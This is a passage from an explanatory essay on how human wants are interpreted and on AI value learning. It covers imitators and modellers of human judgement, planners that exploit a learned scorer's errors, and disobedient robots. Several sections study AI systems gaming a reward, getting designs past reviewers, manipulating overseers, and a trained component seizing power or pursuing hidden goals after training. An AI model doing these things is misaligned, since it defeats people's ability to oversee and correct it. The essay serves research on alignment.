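Armstrong argues that the townspeople can be mistaken even if goals are interpretations, because people share a rough common way of inferring preferences from behaviour, and a departure from it is an error. The townspeople would be wrong because they don't interpret the traders as they would interpret themselves or their friends. Armstrong accepts that some uncertainty will always remain, since people's ways of interpreting differ somewhat. Failed predictions can also reveal a misreading, as when the townspeople expect the traders to act together and the traders don't.

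These safeguards are weakest for those who can't describe themselves. Newborn babies couldn't contradict the doctors who thought they felt no pain, and brain-injured patients who can't move can't correct the people at their bedside. People also make the opposite mistake by attributing motives to the weather and the stock market. Even if everyone agrees that a storm is angry, that isn't evidence that the storm wants anything, so anyone stating the premise has to specify whom it covers.

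### Wants as patterns

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares two views of what makes it true that someone believes something, and Dennett's own answer also covers desire. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside a person that observers can guess at. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends partly on what the observer is interested in. Dennett thinks each view is partly right.

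An observer who takes Dennett's intentional stance treats someone as a rational agent, works out what she ought to believe given what she has been exposed to, works out what she ought to want, and predicts that she will act on those beliefs to get it. If this predicts her behaviour reliably in many different circumstances, then in Dennett's view she really does have beliefs and desires. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but whether it predicts her behaviour is an objective fact.

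Dennett imagines Martians who can predict human behaviour by calculating the path of every particle. A woman answers the telephone, learns that her husband is bringing his boss to dinner within the hour, and asks him to pick up some wine. A human who overhears this predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martians can make the same prediction, but only with an enormous amount of information about the route. Dennett thinks that if they never described people as having beliefs and desires, they would miss something real. For example, a stockbroker could place the same order with countless different finger movements, and the market would respond the same way to all of them.

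A description of preferences can fit behaviour and still be useless for predicting it. One could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This fits the lectern's behaviour, but we already knew that it would stay put, and we chose its wants to match. The three odd descriptions of Alice have the same defect. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows her whole policy and has nothing left to predict, whereas a real observer has seen only a few afternoons. If he thinks Alice wants coffee, he can predict that she will be interested in another café round the corner, but assuming that she wants whatever she does would not help him predict anything.

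Prediction still doesn't rule out an Alice who hates coffee and reliably acts against her own wishes, because that description makes the same predictions as the sensible one. Excluding it takes an assumption, as the theorem would suggest, and Dennett's method assumes from the start that people are roughly rational and want what they ought to want.

Dennett also accepts that there is sometimes no fact about exactly what a person believes or wants, for example when people deceive themselves. Language can make wants look more definite than they are. If someone orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many, the customer has to give a number he may never have had in mind. Similarly, a labeller who has to choose between two replies must give a definite answer even if she had no definite preference.

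### Radical interpretation

Donald Davidson approached the same problem through language, asking how someone could interpret a speaker without knowing what her words mean or what she believes. The abstract of his *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) explains that the interpreter has to work out both at once. *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, by Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, says the interpreter can start by finding out that the speaker holds a sentence true, before knowing what it means.

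Suppose a woman holds a certain sentence true whenever it rains. The sentence probably means that it is raining if she is usually right about the weather, but it could mean that it is dry if she is always wrong. As with the Alice who acts against her own wishes, one can reverse the meaning and the competence together without changing the behaviour. Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*, under which the interpreter treats speakers as mostly consistent and mostly right. He thinks this is more than a useful guess. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Conceptual schemes*, he holds that beliefs are true by their nature, because of what it takes to attribute them correctly. He allows that individual beliefs can be false, but only against a background of true ones.

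In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) extends the question to everything about a person's mind. He asks how all the physical facts about a man called Karl, down to the particles in his brain, determine what Karl believes, wants and means, rather than how we could find this out. He answers that the correct account of Karl's mind is the one that best conforms to our common-sense principles about people, which he thinks define what "belief" and "desire" mean.

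Two of Lewis's six principles matter most here. The *rationalisation principle* requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis's version of charity requires Karl to believe and want what he ought to, which in practice means what we would believe and want in his place. Lewis answers the complaint that this is only our opinion by asking, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" He also allows for Karl's history. If Karl's evidence was misleading, we should attribute to him the mistakes we would have made with it, and we should accept that his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

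The rationalisation principle rules out the descriptions on which Alice wants nothing or does the opposite of what she wants, since neither gives her a good reason to go to the café. Charity counts against the description on which her basic desire at a quarter past three is to try a locked door. On Lewis's view, these descriptions no longer use "want" in its ordinary sense, so they aren't rival theories about what she wants. By charity, we should also attribute the mistake about the closed café to Alice, because she had no reason to know that it was shut.

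Lewis accepts that when no account of a person satisfies all his principles, several compromises may be equally good. He suggests the confused desires of a compulsive thief as an example. But he refuses to believe that two very different accounts could both satisfy the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that a principle was missing. This is an article of faith, and he calls it a credo. But the theorem doesn't refute it, because Armstrong and Mindermann require only that a pair fits the behaviour and is simple.

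In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis changed his mind about interpreting Karl in isolation. He compares Karl to a faulty pocket calculator. In normal calculators of that model, a certain physical state stores a certain number. When the faulty one is in this state, we say it has stored the number too, even though the state doesn't have its usual effects. In the same way, Karl might want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most humans, even if nothing he does suggests it. One of the patients who responded to commands only on a brain scan could likewise want something without showing it, if her brain were in the state that produces the usual signs in other people.

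### Preferences that earn their place

If something like this view is right, Steiner wants an AI to model humans the way humans model humans. He doesn't think there is one true model of a person that contains her true values. He compares values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within limits and doesn't describe every molecule. He also uses different models of himself, neither of which is the real one. He thinks of himself as someone who divides the day into activities when he says that he likes dancing, but he thinks of momentary sensations when he says that he likes the taste of sugar.

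Steiner judges which preferences to attribute to someone using a measure he calls *competence*. A preference is competent if assuming it greatly helps to predict the person, relative to how much it complicates the model. One way to measure this is to subtract bits of complexity from bits of predictive usefulness.

For instance, suppose an observer has no idea whether Alice will go to the café on each of 100 afternoons. If he gives even odds every time, he needs 100 bits to record what she does. If he assumes that she likes coffee after lunch, and can therefore predict each afternoon with 90 percent reliability, an efficient record takes about 47 bits. If the assumption takes 20 bits to state, its competence is 100 − 47 − 20, or 33 bits. Suppose Alice also says she prefers two bananas to one, but says the opposite when the question is worded differently, and her answers help to predict nothing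 else. Describing that preference may take more bits than it saves, even though she said she had it.

Competence also has problems, several of which Steiner raises himself. It measures how useful a preference is to the observer, which can differ from how much the preference matters to the person. Alice may care deeply about a value she is still vague about, yet choose her snacks with perfect regularity. The measure also works only if some models are excluded. The most predictive model might treat people as wanting to obey the laws of physics, and a model that left out human limits would imply that people who fail to cure cancer want there to be cancer. Steiner relies on common sense to exclude such models and calls this step "magic", meaning that it should be possible but nobody knows how to do it. The choice of models therefore reintroduces the normative assumptions.

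If there is no true model of a person's values, we can't define an AI's failure as departing from the person's true values. Steiner suggests comparing models with one another instead. Trainers once gave a fish for each piece of rubbish a dolphin brought from the pool, and the dolphins began to hoard rubbish and tear it into pieces. Every reasonable model of the trainers implies that they wanted a clean pool, so we can call this a failure without settling deeper questions about their values.

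Steiner wants the AI to be cautious where reasonable models disagree. Suppose nine models of your tastes rate a meal 2 out of 10, while a tenth rates it 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one were true and each were equally likely, the average rating would be about 102 and the AI should serve the meal. Steiner thinks no model is the true one, so the disagreement is itself a reason to avoid the meal. Someone who disagrees with him about truth could still avoid it, because a rating of 1,000 out of 10 is good evidence that the model no longer works.

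### Preferences as states of mind

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies human motivation, suggested that Steiner could drop the word "model" from nearly everything he says. In Byrnes's view, people simply have many preferences, some of which conflict, especially in unfamiliar situations. Someone deciding whether to divert a runaway trolley, so that it kills one person instead of five, dislikes killing people and likes saving lives. Steiner accepted the rewording but pointed out that people with very different views could use the same words. Byrnes replied that Steiner was asking how an AI would describe what a person wants, whereas he was asking what in the brain produces her motivation. If Byrnes's question has an answer, a description of a person's wants might be wrong about something in her brain, however well it predicted her.

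The philosopher Daniel Hausman (2023) also treats preferences as part of the mind. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, he argues that preferences in economics are a person's own overall comparisons of the alternatives, and he rejects the theory that choices simply reveal them. On this view, Alice may prefer company to coffee, misjudge where to find company, and misdescribe her preference when asked.

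Research on self-knowledge gives this view some support. In Wu's experiment, after the responses were swapped, people defended AI responses they had rejected a moment earlier, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. If sincerely stating a preference were enough to create it, these people would have changed their preferences after the swap. Perhaps a few did, but most were probably wrong about what they had chosen and why.

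Other findings are harder to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. They also describe a 1974 study in which some participants contradicted their earlier statements after the researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice. When a person gives two conflicting answers, one may be mistaken, or she may have had no settled view to report. Other evidence, such as her behaviour, can help show which is more likely. If Alice says she goes out for coffee but stays longer whenever the café is busy and leaves when it empties, she is probably wrong about why she goes. If her behaviour is as changeable as her answers, she may have no settled preference.

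Byrnes also disagreed with Armstrong about how strange the concept of wanting is. He suggested that people can learn it from examples, as they learn what a doorknob is. Armstrong replied that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents, and two very different interpretations can be equally valid even when we know every physical fact. Byrnes then imagined a new factory worker whose colleague sometimes hits a machine and says it was "flooping". After enough examples, the worker associates flooping with a certain noise, a loose belt and a slipped gear, although some cases remain unclear. Byrnes thinks even aliens could learn "wants to take a walk" in this way.

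Byrnes's example weakens the case for applying the theorem to everyday wants. He isn't surprised that no reward function fits people best, because he thinks people aren't the kind of thing the formula describes. The theorem may then show that "reward function plus planner" represents wants poorly, without undermining the ordinary concept of a want. But the aliens would learn from examples that humans had labelled, so they would acquire the human concept, and the examples wouldn't settle the unclear cases.

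Facts about the brain could also help when behaviour doesn't settle what someone wants. In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), Shah points out that even if we have successfully explained a system's behaviour by its goals so far, we need to know something about how the system works to say why the explanation should hold in completely new situations. He was discussing AI systems, but the same applies to Alice and the café full of artificial customers. Her past visits are equally consistent with wanting company and wanting background noise, and knowing what happens in her brain when she is among people might favour one of these explanations. Lewis could accept this too, since the physical facts about Karl include facts about his brain.

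### Evidence and constitution

Human interpretations may be *evidence* of what people want, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, or they may *constitute* what people want, as people's acceptance of a banknote makes it money. Armstrong's premise that interpretations are informative requires only that they be evidence. He moves towards the second view when he says that goals are interpretations we put on agents.

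Ben can still be wrong if the second claim is true, just as a shopkeeper can be wrong about whether a banknote is money, even though only people's acceptance makes it money. But it matters which interpretations count. If the first answer someone gives determined what Alice wanted, it would be true that she wanted a walk until somebody moved the van, and true afterwards that she had wanted a coffee. People don't interpret each other this way. If Ben learned that she had tried the door, he would say that he had been wrong about what she wanted, not that what she wanted had changed.

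Suppose instead that the standard is the judgement people would reach if they had all the relevant evidence and time to think about it. Call this J*. Alice wanted a coffee if J* is "coffee", whatever Ben said. A modeller can then treat Ben's actual judgement J as evidence of J*:

P(J* | J, e) ∝ P(J | J*, e) · P(J*).

This is the earlier formula with J* in place of θ. An imitator that predicts J still makes Ben's mistake, which a modeller can still correct. The doctors of 1985 were also wrong by this standard, because evidence about newborns' stress responses helped change the profession's judgement. People who justify a response they never chose are also wrong if they would withdraw the justification once they saw what had happened.

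The two claims differ on whether everyone could be wrong about what people want even after any amount of evidence and thought. Suppose humans interpret one another in a way that misreads some group, and no evidence could correct this. Everyone is wrong about that group if interpretations are only evidence, but nobody is wrong if J* constitutes what its members want. Lewis's view falls between the two, because it holds that the best account of a person is correct even if no human would ever work it out.

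The two views also differ when the best-informed judges remain evenly divided, for example over whether Alice goes to the café for coffee or for company. If their judgements are evidence of what she wants, there may be an answer they have missed, but if their judgements constitute what she wants, there is nothing more to know. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* makes the same distinction in explaining the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean a rabbit or an attached part of a rabbit, and whenever one is present, so is the other. Quine concludes that there is no fact about which of them the word refers to, however much we learn about the speaker.

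J* may not be unique, because people could reach different judgements from the same evidence if the order of the arguments changes what they conclude. We would want to exclude judgements that result from manipulation, but recognising manipulation already requires a view about what the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with a model of someone whose behaviour changes under outside influence, such as a manipulative advertisement. Her behaviour is equally consistent with her now wanting the product and with the advertisement overriding her unchanged wants.

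Lewis suggests two ways to describe a person's wants when the best accounts of them conflict. One can attribute to the person only the wants that all the accounts include, or every want that any of them includes. An assistant could use the first as a cautious rule. If Alice goes out for coffee according to some accounts and for company according to others, all of them can still include a desire to be in a café. The assistant could then tell her about another café nearby, but it would not buy her a coffee machine.

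## What is lost if an AI only predicts human interpretations

How much people lose by relying on an imitator depends on what they ask it and how its answers are used. An imitator used as an adviser makes the same mistakes as the people it copies, which often does little harm. But if a system searches through many plans with the imitator's predictions as its goal, it can fail even at tasks that people judge well.

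### An imitator as an adviser

Suppose a man drops his keys down a drain and kneels to look for them. Nearly everyone would say he wants them back, so an AI that only predicts human interpretations will give the same answer, and it can suggest a magnet on a string. An AI that infers his preferences would reach the same conclusion with more work, so the man loses nothing by asking the first AI.

People lose more when all the judges share a mistake, as doctors once did in believing that newborn babies didn't feel pain. An AI that only predicted the doctors' judgments would not have given better advice until they changed their minds, whereas one that inferred the babies' preferences from independent evidence might have improved sooner. The loss is the delay between the evidence appearing and the doctors accepting it, during which babies would have suffered.

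Suppose a woman's roof leaks, and the builder paints over the damp patch on her ceiling instead of mending the tiles. She sees a clean ceiling and says the job is done. An AI with a moisture sensor in the loft has the information to warn her that the roof still leaks. But if the AI only predicts what she would say, it will answer yes when asked whether she got what she wanted, and she won't get the warning.

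One could instead ask the imitator what she would say if she had seen the sensor reading. This would recover the warning, but only if whoever asks already knows that the reading matters. In the SmartVault, where the AI's plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, nobody knows which facts to include in the question.

The loss is different when a situation is so new that the person's wants don't settle the answer. Steiner gives the example of wanting to stay healthy. Today, a doctor who keeps a patient's organs working satisfies her whether she wants to be healthy in general or to keep her body as it is. If surgeons could replace each organ with a better machine, these two wants would lead to different choices, and what she has said and done may not show which want is hers. An imitator will answer anyway, so she won't learn that the question was open. Even if it reports that 60 percent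 of people would accept the machines, she learns how other people differ and may still be undecided herself.

### An imitator as a goal

People usually ask an adviser about plans they have already thought of. A planner generates its own plans, perhaps thousands, and carries out the one with the highest predicted approval.

Suppose an imitator badly overrates one plan in a thousand. An adviser with this fault will mislead people about once in a thousand consultations. If the errors are independent, a planner that uses the imitator to score 1,000 plans has a 63 percent chance of badly overrating at least one, and with 10,000 plans it is almost certain to do so. If the error lifts a bad plan above all the good ones, the planner will choose that plan.

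*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a text generator has three possible outputs. The score is 60 percent true acceptability and 40 percent an irrelevant feature.

| Output | How often the generator produces it | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
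| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score correctly ranks A above B, and these make up 98 percent of the outputs, but a system that always picks the highest score will produce C every time. This lowers the average acceptability from about 0.74 without any selection to 0.4.

Language models show the same pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* summarises work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising a model too hard against a learned reward can make its answers score lower on a better reward model. This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the highest-scoring answer from many samples.

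Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured the effect using human judgements of a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer. They trained a policy to copy ten scripted demonstrations. One of the two researchers then watched 300 pairs of short clips and marked the better clip in each pair or answered "can't tell". Excluding the "can't tell" pairs, these judgements agreed with the true ranking 97.6 percent of the time. A small neural network, the scorer, learned to predict the judgements and got 97 percent right on pairs held back from training.

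At each step, the planner made 256 noisy variants of the copied policy's plan and gave more weight to those with higher scores. A gentle search weighted the variants almost equally, while a hard search relied on the few that scored highest.

| How the arm chose its movements | Average true reward | Runs in which the drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copied policy, no planner | 898 | 10 of 10 |
| Hard search using the true reward | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
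| Gentle search using the scorer | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| Hard search using the scorer | 216 | 0 of 20 |

In the hard search using the scorer, the arm pulled at the air about 10 centimetres short of the handle. The failure seems to come from the 55 pairs that the judge couldn't tell apart. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs correctly, a hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. When they left out those 55 and ranked the rest correctly, it never opened the drawer. The attempts in those pairs were nearly equal, but the planner was choosing among plans that differed in the same small ways.

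They also prove how far the planner's results can fall short of what the scorer predicts. The gap is at most

spread of the scorer's errors × distance moved.

The distance measures how unequally the planner weights its variants. It is 0 if all 256 count equally, 1 if the planner averages the best-scoring half, and about 16 if it uses only the top-scoring one. With the same scorer, whose errors have a spread of 0.1, the planner can fall short by up to 0.1 when it averages the best half and by up to 1.6 when it uses only the top one.

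This is a worst case, and hard search doesn't always do harm. When the arm had to open a window, searching hard raised the true reward from 295 to between 375 and 392. The scorer's accuracy on held-back judgements didn't predict whether hard search would help or harm. One scorer for the drawer, trained on simulated judgements, predicted 88 percent of them correctly, but its ranking of the planner's own variants correlated at only 0.07 with the true ranking.

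The obvious remedy is to check the scorer on the plans that the planner considers, but a check by the same judge can't reveal a mistake that the judge and the scorer share. In one method, somebody ranks 100 pairs of these plans, and the planner searches less hard the more the scorer disagrees with the rankings. With correct rankings, the method stopped the planner from searching with the scorer trained on human judgements, and the drawer opened in all 50 runs. When the person whose judgements had trained the scorer did the ranking, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, compared with 10 of 10 when the other researcher did it. The tasks were simulated, the networks were small, and only two people supplied judgements, so the figures may not carry over to larger systems, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

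A planner can also use a modeller's estimates as its goal, and a hard search will find their errors in the same way. But the modeller is better at rejecting plans that merely look good. If it knows that the roof still leaks and that the owner cares about the leak, it gives no credit for painting over the damp patch. The modeller can also keep several hypotheses about what she wants and avoid plans that score well under only one of them. Even so, if all its hypotheses leave out something she cares about, the planner may sacrifice it.

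### What an imitator keeps

A man with diabetes eats a large slice of cake at his daughter's wedding. A modeller that has learned how people give in to temptation may conclude that he doesn't really want the cake, and an assistant acting on this conclusion might ask the waiter to skip his table. Most of the guests would say that he wants to share the cake with his daughter, and an imitator would predict that answer.

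An AI that infers preferences can use a model of human error to improve on people's judgements, but the same model can lead it to dismiss a real want as a bias. An AI that only predicts human interpretations has no error model of its own, so it dismisses a want only where the people it copies would. This gives some protection to the man at the wedding, but little to anyone whose wants other people routinely dismiss.

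People can also recognise an imitator's answers, because they are the kind of thing people say. If the imitator says the man wants to please his daughter, he can agree or explain why he disagrees. A modeller might base its conclusion on thousands of small regularities in his behaviour that he could neither recognise nor dispute.

Even a correct inference doesn't determine what an assistant should do. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) imagines a man who smokes only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. A modeller can infer both that he wants to smoke and that he wouldn't if his beliefs were true, but de Font-Reaulx leaves open which of these wants the AI should follow. Telling him about the risks seems better than silently buying him cigarettes or refusing to, but someone has to build that preference into the system.

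### When to overrule people's judgement

Suppose a modeller and an imitator disagree about the wedding cake, and an assistant has to follow one of them. Let q be the share of such disagreements in which the modeller is right. Compared with following the imitator, following the modeller gains g when it is right and costs c when it is wrong. On average, following it pays only if

q·g > (1 − q)·c.

If the harm of depriving the man of a cake he really wanted is four times the benefit of sparing him one he would regret, we can set g = 1 and c = 4. The condition becomes q > 4 − 4q, so q must exceed 0.8. If the harm and the benefit are equal, q only has to exceed 0.5.

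A modeller can be more accurate than an imitator overall and still fail this test. Suppose that in 1,000 cases both are right 920 times, both give the same wrong answer 30 times, only the modeller is right 30 times, and only the imitator is right 20 times. The modeller is right in 95 percent of cases and the imitator in 94 percent. But they disagree in only 50 cases, and the modeller is right in 30 of those, so q is 0.6. Following the modeller whenever they disagree gains 30 and loses 80.

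The assistant could also ask the man what he wants. Suppose q is 0.7, asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, and the man knows the answer. Always following the modeller loses 0.5 per disagreement on average (0.7 − 0.3 × 4), while asking first gains 0.6. Asking helps much less when the man shares the mistake, because he will repeat it. Showing him the evidence may then help more than asking.

Estimating q is the hard part. For questions like whether the roof leaks, somebody can check, then count how often the modeller was right. But when people disagree about what someone wants, the judges who would settle it may be the ones whose judgement is in doubt. The stakes, g and c, are uncertain for the same reason, since they depend on how much the man cares about the cake.

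*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that obeys each order a person gives with one that acts on the preferences it has inferred from her orders so far. People don't always want obedience. A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. The researchers prove that a robot with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and does better if she sometimes gives the wrong order. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot can eventually gain over obedience, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants, because her orders are poorer evidence.

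The robot can lose this advantage when its model leaves out something she cares about. For example, if the robot assumes that people choose roads only to save time and fuel, it can't explain an order to take the slow coast road, and it will drive her down the motorway instead. A model with extra, irrelevant features is safer. It makes the robot more obedient than it should be, but the robot still does better than one that always obeys.

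Milli and colleagues suggest a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing something. With one common method of inference, a robot with a good model should nearly always obey a person's first order, because it has no other evidence about her yet. If the robot is about to disobey that order, its model is probably incomplete and it should obey. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

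### Answers for situations nobody has met

An AI that imitates human judgments can do no better than the people it imitates in situations they have never considered. Steiner thinks this makes imitation inadequate for a powerful AI, and would count an AI that did exactly what a human would choose as a failure. If a system trains on many human answers to moral questions, predicting people's answers to similar questions is a typical machine learning task. Answering questions about situations unlike any in the training data is harder. Similarly, a system that has learned to write the numbers up to 20 in binary may fail on 33. Giving better answers than people did is a different task from either.

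A commenter replied that any highly capable AI will need to generalise well anyway, so better machine learning might solve the problem without special methods for human values. The system could look for every reasonable way of extending people's answers, construct cases where these extensions give different results, and ask people about those cases. A visitor to a foreign country learns its values in much the same way. The system wouldn't have to generalise perfectly if it recognised when it was unsure and asked.

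Such a system might ask the woman who wants to stay healthy whether she would accept a mechanical heart, then a mechanical hand with no sense of touch. Her answers could reveal a good deal about why she cares about her body. But Steiner doubts that people answer such questions reliably. They contradict themselves, and sometimes say foolish things about remote situations to protect their self-image. A system that asks about what it is most uncertain of will also tend to ask the questions people find hardest, and may then treat their answers as strong evidence. He therefore wants the system to model the people who answer.

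The commenter objected that if no human can be trusted with such decisions, people can't be trusted to build the AI correctly either. This is a fair point against demanding perfect judges, but it doesn't show that every answer deserves the same trust. If the woman gives the same answer a week later and when the question is reworded, the system has some reason to rely on it. If her answer changes each time, more questions of this kind probably won't help.

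Many new situations are easier than this, because what people want there follows from other things they want. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, since a scorpion threatens health and safety, which nearly everyone values. Values of this kind are instrumental, meaning that people hold them for the sake of something else. In another example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. If she wants the vaccination for no other reason, its value to her is

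how bad the flu would be × how much she expects the vaccination to lower her risk.

If a woman rates getting the flu at −100 and expects a vaccination to cut her risk from 10 to 4 percent, the vaccination is worth 6 to her. She would therefore want anything else that lowered her risk as much and had the same drawbacks, even a treatment that nobody has invented yet.

An imitator could get the scorpion right too, because anyone would say the same about it. The structure matters more when the judges lack a relevant fact. If a blood test shows that Miriam is already immune, the vaccination is worth nothing to her by this formula, but an imitator of friends who haven't seen the test will still recommend it. But the structure can't settle conflicts between basic wants. A modeller might learn that the woman in the organ example values both her health and her body as it is, and still have no way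 to decide between them.

In a later essay, *Goodhart*, Steiner is more favourable to one form of imitation, an AI that thinks in human patterns, only faster, for longer and somewhat better. He thinks it would do fairly well, because it would share people's wide range of concerns and caution about extreme outcomes. But the further designers push such a system beyond human speed and skill, the less reason there is to expect its behaviour to reflect the values of the human reasoning it imitates.

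He also argues that the idea of a human preference breaks down in strange enough situations, and that a trustworthy AI would recognise and avoid them. A commenter pointed out that every option may be unfamiliar when an AI is inventing new technology. The AI could still avoid a single proposal, such as rebuilding everyone's body, but avoidance is less useful as a rule for a century of inventions.

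### Whether imitating people is safe

Cohen and Hutter make a narrower case for imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, arguing that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An advanced system should imitate humans well, so it is unlikely to take control and let everyone die, which would be an extremely poor imitation.

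Cohen and Hutter answer six objections, most of which involve some part of the imitator pursuing its own ends. One objection is that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so the system may learn it instead, and the best way to achieve most goals might be to seize power first. They reply that the system has to fit all its data, and nobody in the data behaves like that. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from someone who takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

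Another objection is that a system able to imitate human planning must contain a component that can plan, and that this component could start acting on its plans. One reply is that working out a plan doesn't carry it out. The system might work out which emails a factory manager would send to order parts, but no parts would arrive unless something sent the emails.

They give more attention to the worry that part of the system might imitate people during training and pursue another goal afterwards. They think training would tend to gradually remove such a part, because its only useful contribution would be to approve the imitation each time, and something much simpler could do that. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive, because it depends partly on how future systems are built.

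The simple argument is persuasive about a single, accurate imitation of a person. It seems weaker for a million fast copies working together, which might do things no human has done even if each copy were accurate. The argument also concerns only extinction, so an imitator of doctors from 1985 would pass Cohen and Hutter's test and still advise against pain relief for babies.

The defence doesn't extend to planners either. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be as competent as possible, which they do consider dangerous. A common compromise is to let a system pursue a reward but penalise it for departing from what an imitator would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which Cohen co-wrote, argues that this is less robust than it sounds, because an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty about people will give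 some probability to strange actions it can't rule out, and the planner can exploit these.

The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator, which takes only actions it is confident a person might take and asks for help when it is too unsure. It summarizes the usual rule as "don't do anything you know I would never do" and its own as "don't do anything I might never do". The drawback is that people may have to keep answering the imitator's requests for help.

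### Leaving the hard questions to people

The Alignment Research Center's report on latent knowledge suggests having an AI keep people safe while they work out for themselves what they want. Someone would then have to check that those people are safe. According to an appendix, this would require honest answers only to fairly simple questions about what is happening. For example, if cameras show happy people going about their lives, someone would want to know whether they are the same people as yesterday, and whether they are actors or moving pictures.

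Christiano and colleagues sketch how such answers could guide an AI. A person asks it about the possible versions of herself that might exist tomorrow, depending on what the AI does. She will probably prefer a version who has eaten to one who has missed a meal. She then delegates to the version she prefers, who chooses among versions of herself a day later, and so on. The AI predicts this chain of choices and picks the action the last person in it would like best. Today's person only has to judge which of tomorrow's people she would trust to continue, not the distant future.

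The AI in this proposal still predicts human judgements, but it gives the judges accurate information. The woman with the leaking roof would learn that the loft was wet, which removes the loss that occurs when judges can't see an outcome. She could leave the question about mechanical organs to a wiser version of herself. But the AI would act on people's current moral views, so mistakes that everyone shares would continue until people corrected them.

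The AI might find it easier to make future people content with bad results than to get good results. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have people judge possible futures they don't live in, so that the AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants of a future easy to please.

Someone might manipulate a person without her noticing. In one thought experiment, a brilliant marketer chooses a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer to decide, five years later, to devote her life to making paper clips. She can't find anything wrong with how she reached this decision. But before watching, she wouldn't have cared which of many advertisements she saw, and after almost any other one she would have thought the paper clips a bad idea. An AI could compare these possible futures and discount the one that stands out, without understanding how the advertisement worked.

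This comparison can also mislead. Suppose people could breathe many different atmospheres without immediate harm, but slowly lost their reason in all but the normal one. Their sane conclusions, reached in normal air, would then be the unusual ones. Under the proposal, the AI would favour conditions close to those that humans are adapted to. This part is presented as a best guess that needs much more work.

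The approach assumes that the AI can keep people safe while it competes for resources on their behalf, and that people are basically reasonable. Small errors at each step could still add up over a long chain of delegation. Christiano and colleagues answer that people already run this risk, since everyone's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. That seems right, although an AI could make people change much faster.

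### The case against modelling people at all

An AI that predicts human judgments needs a detailed model of how people judge, and an AI that infers their preferences also needs to model where those judgments go wrong. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that both kinds of knowledge bring risks, and that researchers should put more effort into safe systems that work without either.

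Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an AI to design a public transport system for a new city. People test it on invented cities, and its designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transport and little about people, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also has a detailed model of what people approve of, the design may look good because it suits the reviewers. They compare this to an exam, where a high score is better evidence of knowledge if the student studied the subject rather than past papers.

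An imitator has mainly studied the past papers. A modeller should care about the buses, but its error model is in effect a list of what the reviewers tend to overlook. If the modeller's goal is slightly wrong, that list would help it get a bad design past them.

Programming errors are also more dangerous in a system that represents human values. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the goal in a system for solving abstract puzzles, the system will probably just fail to solve them. The same error in a system that represents human values could make it pursue what people most want to avoid. If a system's goal is to promote those values, outsiders could also try to coerce it by threatening what people value. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be able to suffer, a possibility that Nick Bostrom calls "mind crime".

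It is hard to get anything useful from a system that knows nothing about people. Programmers would have to go back to writing out its goals in full. Shah, who debated the question with Garrabrant, doubted that AI could go well with very little modelling of humans. People need to oversee how a system reasons as well as what it produces, and their feedback inevitably teaches it about them. Shah agreed that it makes sense to direct AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, which depend much more on understanding people.

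Garrabrant's main concern was whether overseers could tell what a system is doing. He thought they might learn to distinguish a system thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he was much less hopeful that they could tell whether a system thinking about people was trying to help or manipulate them. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that developers should probably decide early whether a system will model people, because if modelling people is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad idea, it is best avoided entirely.
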